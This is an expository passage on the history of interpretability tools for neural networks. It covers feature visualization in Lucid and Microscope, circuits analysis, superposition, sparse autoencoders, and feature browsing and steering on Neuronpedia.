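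Olah and Satyanarayan (2018) released the software for their article as a library called Lucid, with notebooks that run on Google's computers. A reader could make a new optimized image by opening a web page and clicking a button. Readers no longer had to compile Caffe, a step that had kept many people from using the toolbox.

OpenAI Microscope extended the catalogue to eight vision networks in April 2020. OpenAI wanted researchers to be able to examine units quickly and share their findings. According to InfoQ (2020), the site offers optimized images, top images, and plots of how units respond to families of synthetic images. Such a plot could show how a unit's activation changes as a line turns through every angle, including weak and moderate responses as well as the strongest.

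Microscope has a much larger collection than the toolbox but no live camera. Someone who looked up a unit like conv5_2 would find the dog faces and could easily miss the flowers.

A smaller browser on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models and data, covers GoogLeNet, also called Inception V1. Its page *conv2d0 · Channel 0* is laid out to show one neuron's optimized image, its top ten images, and the part of each that activates the neuron most. The text describes these pictures as "interpretability evidence, not definitive semantic labels". The lecture note about conv5_151 doesn't include this caution.

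### Reading the connections between units

Pictures of a unit suggest what it responds to, but they don't show how the network computes the response. *Zoom in* (Olah, 2020) introduced a series of articles about circuits, which are small groups of units and the weights that connect them. The articles proposed that researchers could find meaningful algorithms in those weights.

In a made-up example, a unit that responds to cars receives input from a wheel unit and a window unit in the layer below. Its weight for wheels is 0.8 in the bottom row of its filter and zero in the top row. Its weight for windows is 0.5 in the top row and −0.6 in the bottom row. If an upright car produces an activation of 2 for wheels at the bottom and 2 for windows at the top, the sum is 2 × 0.8 + 2 × 0.5 = 2.6. If the car is upside down, the wheels contribute nothing and the windows contribute 2 × (−0.6) = −1.2, which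 the rectifier turns into zero.

Judging by the weights, then, the unit should respond to cars only when they are upright. Someone with a live tool could test this by turning a toy car upside down. A description based on top images alone would probably be "cars", because few photographs show cars upside down.

*A guided tour of the first five layers of InceptionV1* sorts the network's first 1,056 neurons into groups, such as colour detectors, and illustrates some circuits, including one that builds small circles from curves. These layers are the easiest place to start because they have relatively few neurons and are close to the image. The sorting depends on the researchers' judgment, as the names of detectors did in 2015, but the weights provide a second source of evidence. For example, a lack of strong connections to curve detectors would be evidence against labelling a neuron a circle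 detector.

This method is harder to use with polysemantic units. Suppose a later unit has a large weight on a unit that responds to both dog faces and flowers. The connection could help the later unit recognize dogs, flowers or both, and the weight alone isn't enough to tell which.

### Why learned features replaced raw units

Polysemantic units may develop because a layer such as conv5 has to represent more things than it has units. A network can fit them in by giving each its own pattern across several units, and these patterns can share units if few of the things appear at once. Researchers call this superposition.

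If so, interpreting units one at a time is a poor way to find out what a layer represents. One alternative is to study whole patterns of activation. *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* treats the activations of all the units at one image position as a list of numbers and makes a synthetic image for it. These images show what combinations of units represent, but they don't separate a combination into parts, such as the fur and grass in a patch that contains both.

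A sparse autoencoder tries to recover the parts. It learns from a large collection of activation lists, without any labels. From a list $\phi$, it computes a longer list of feature activations $f$, then uses them to reconstruct the original:

$$f = \max(0,\, W\phi + b), \qquad \hat{\phi} = c + \sum_k f_k\, d_k.$$

The matrix *W* and the lists *b* and *c* contain trained weights. Each $d_k$ is a direction of length one that specifies how strongly feature *k* involves each unit. Training reduces

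$$\lVert \phi - \hat{\phi} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_k f_k,$$

where the first term measures the reconstruction error and the second penalizes using many features at once. A larger *λ* produces fewer active features but a less accurate reconstruction.

Consider a layer with only two units and three things to represent. Dog faces produce the activations (1, 0), text produces (0, 1) and flowers produce (0.71, 0.71). The first unit is polysemantic because it responds to both dog faces and flowers. If an image produces (0.71, 0.71), two combinations of features reconstruct it equally well:

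| Combination | Dog faces | Flowers | Text | Reconstruction | Sum of feature activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers alone | 0 | 1 | 0 | (0.71, 0.71) | 1 |
| A dog's face and text | 0.71 | 0 | 0.71 | (0.71, 0.71) | 1.42 |

The penalty favours flowers alone because the sum is smaller. That is usually right if the three things rarely appear together, but it would be wrong for a photograph of a dog beside a sign. A sparse autoencoder's features are therefore also guesses about how best to divide up a layer.

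The sparse autoencoder method is consistent with two earlier findings, that some directions in a layer are more meaningful than others and that a well-chosen mixture of units often represents a concept better than the best single unit. Fong and Vedaldi needed labelled images to choose their mixtures, but a sparse autoencoder's search for mixtures is not limited to labelled concepts.

There is little evidence that the 2015 toolbox prompted this change. Conv5_2 was an early example of the problem, but the work on learned features grew more directly out of the Circuits articles. Chris Olah, who co-wrote them, later led research on language models at Anthropic, where in 2023 his team used sparse autoencoders to look for features.

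### Browsers for learned features

A learned feature has an activation for every input, so researchers can inspect it with the methods they used for units. For example, in their 2026 experiments, Colin and colleagues showed people views of each feature much like those stored in the toolbox.

Neuronpedia, a public website, has similar pages for language models. Each page covers one feature and lists the passages of text that activate it most, with the relevant words highlighted. Visitors can also type in their own text and see where the feature activates. This restores the live testing that was missing from catalogues such as Microscope. If a feature seems to respond to dogs, a visitor can replace "dog" with "wolf" or "tulip" and see whether the feature still activates.

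The site also has labels written by language models. A program gives a model passages that activate a feature and asks for a short description. This makes it practical to label far more features than people could examine, but a label based only on top examples has the same weaknesses as those examples. To check a label, a researcher can have another model use it to predict the feature's activations on new text, including passages that activate the feature weakly or not at all.

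Another addition is steering, in which the user changes a feature while the model is running. The program adds a multiple of the feature's direction to the layer's activations,

$$\phi' = \phi + \alpha\, d_k,$$

and the model continues from the changed values. If increasing a supposed "dog" feature makes a language model write about dogs, the feature's direction affects the output in the way the label suggests. The 2015 toolbox had no comparable control, so its users could see that a unit responded to a face but couldn't change the unit and watch the effect on the classification.

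The result depends on the size of the change, *α*. With a small *α*, the output may stay the same because other features carry the same information. A large *α* can produce activations unlike any in normal use, and the model may start to repeat itself or write nonsense. A successful test therefore shows what the direction can do at a given strength, which may differ from what the feature does when the model reads ordinary text.
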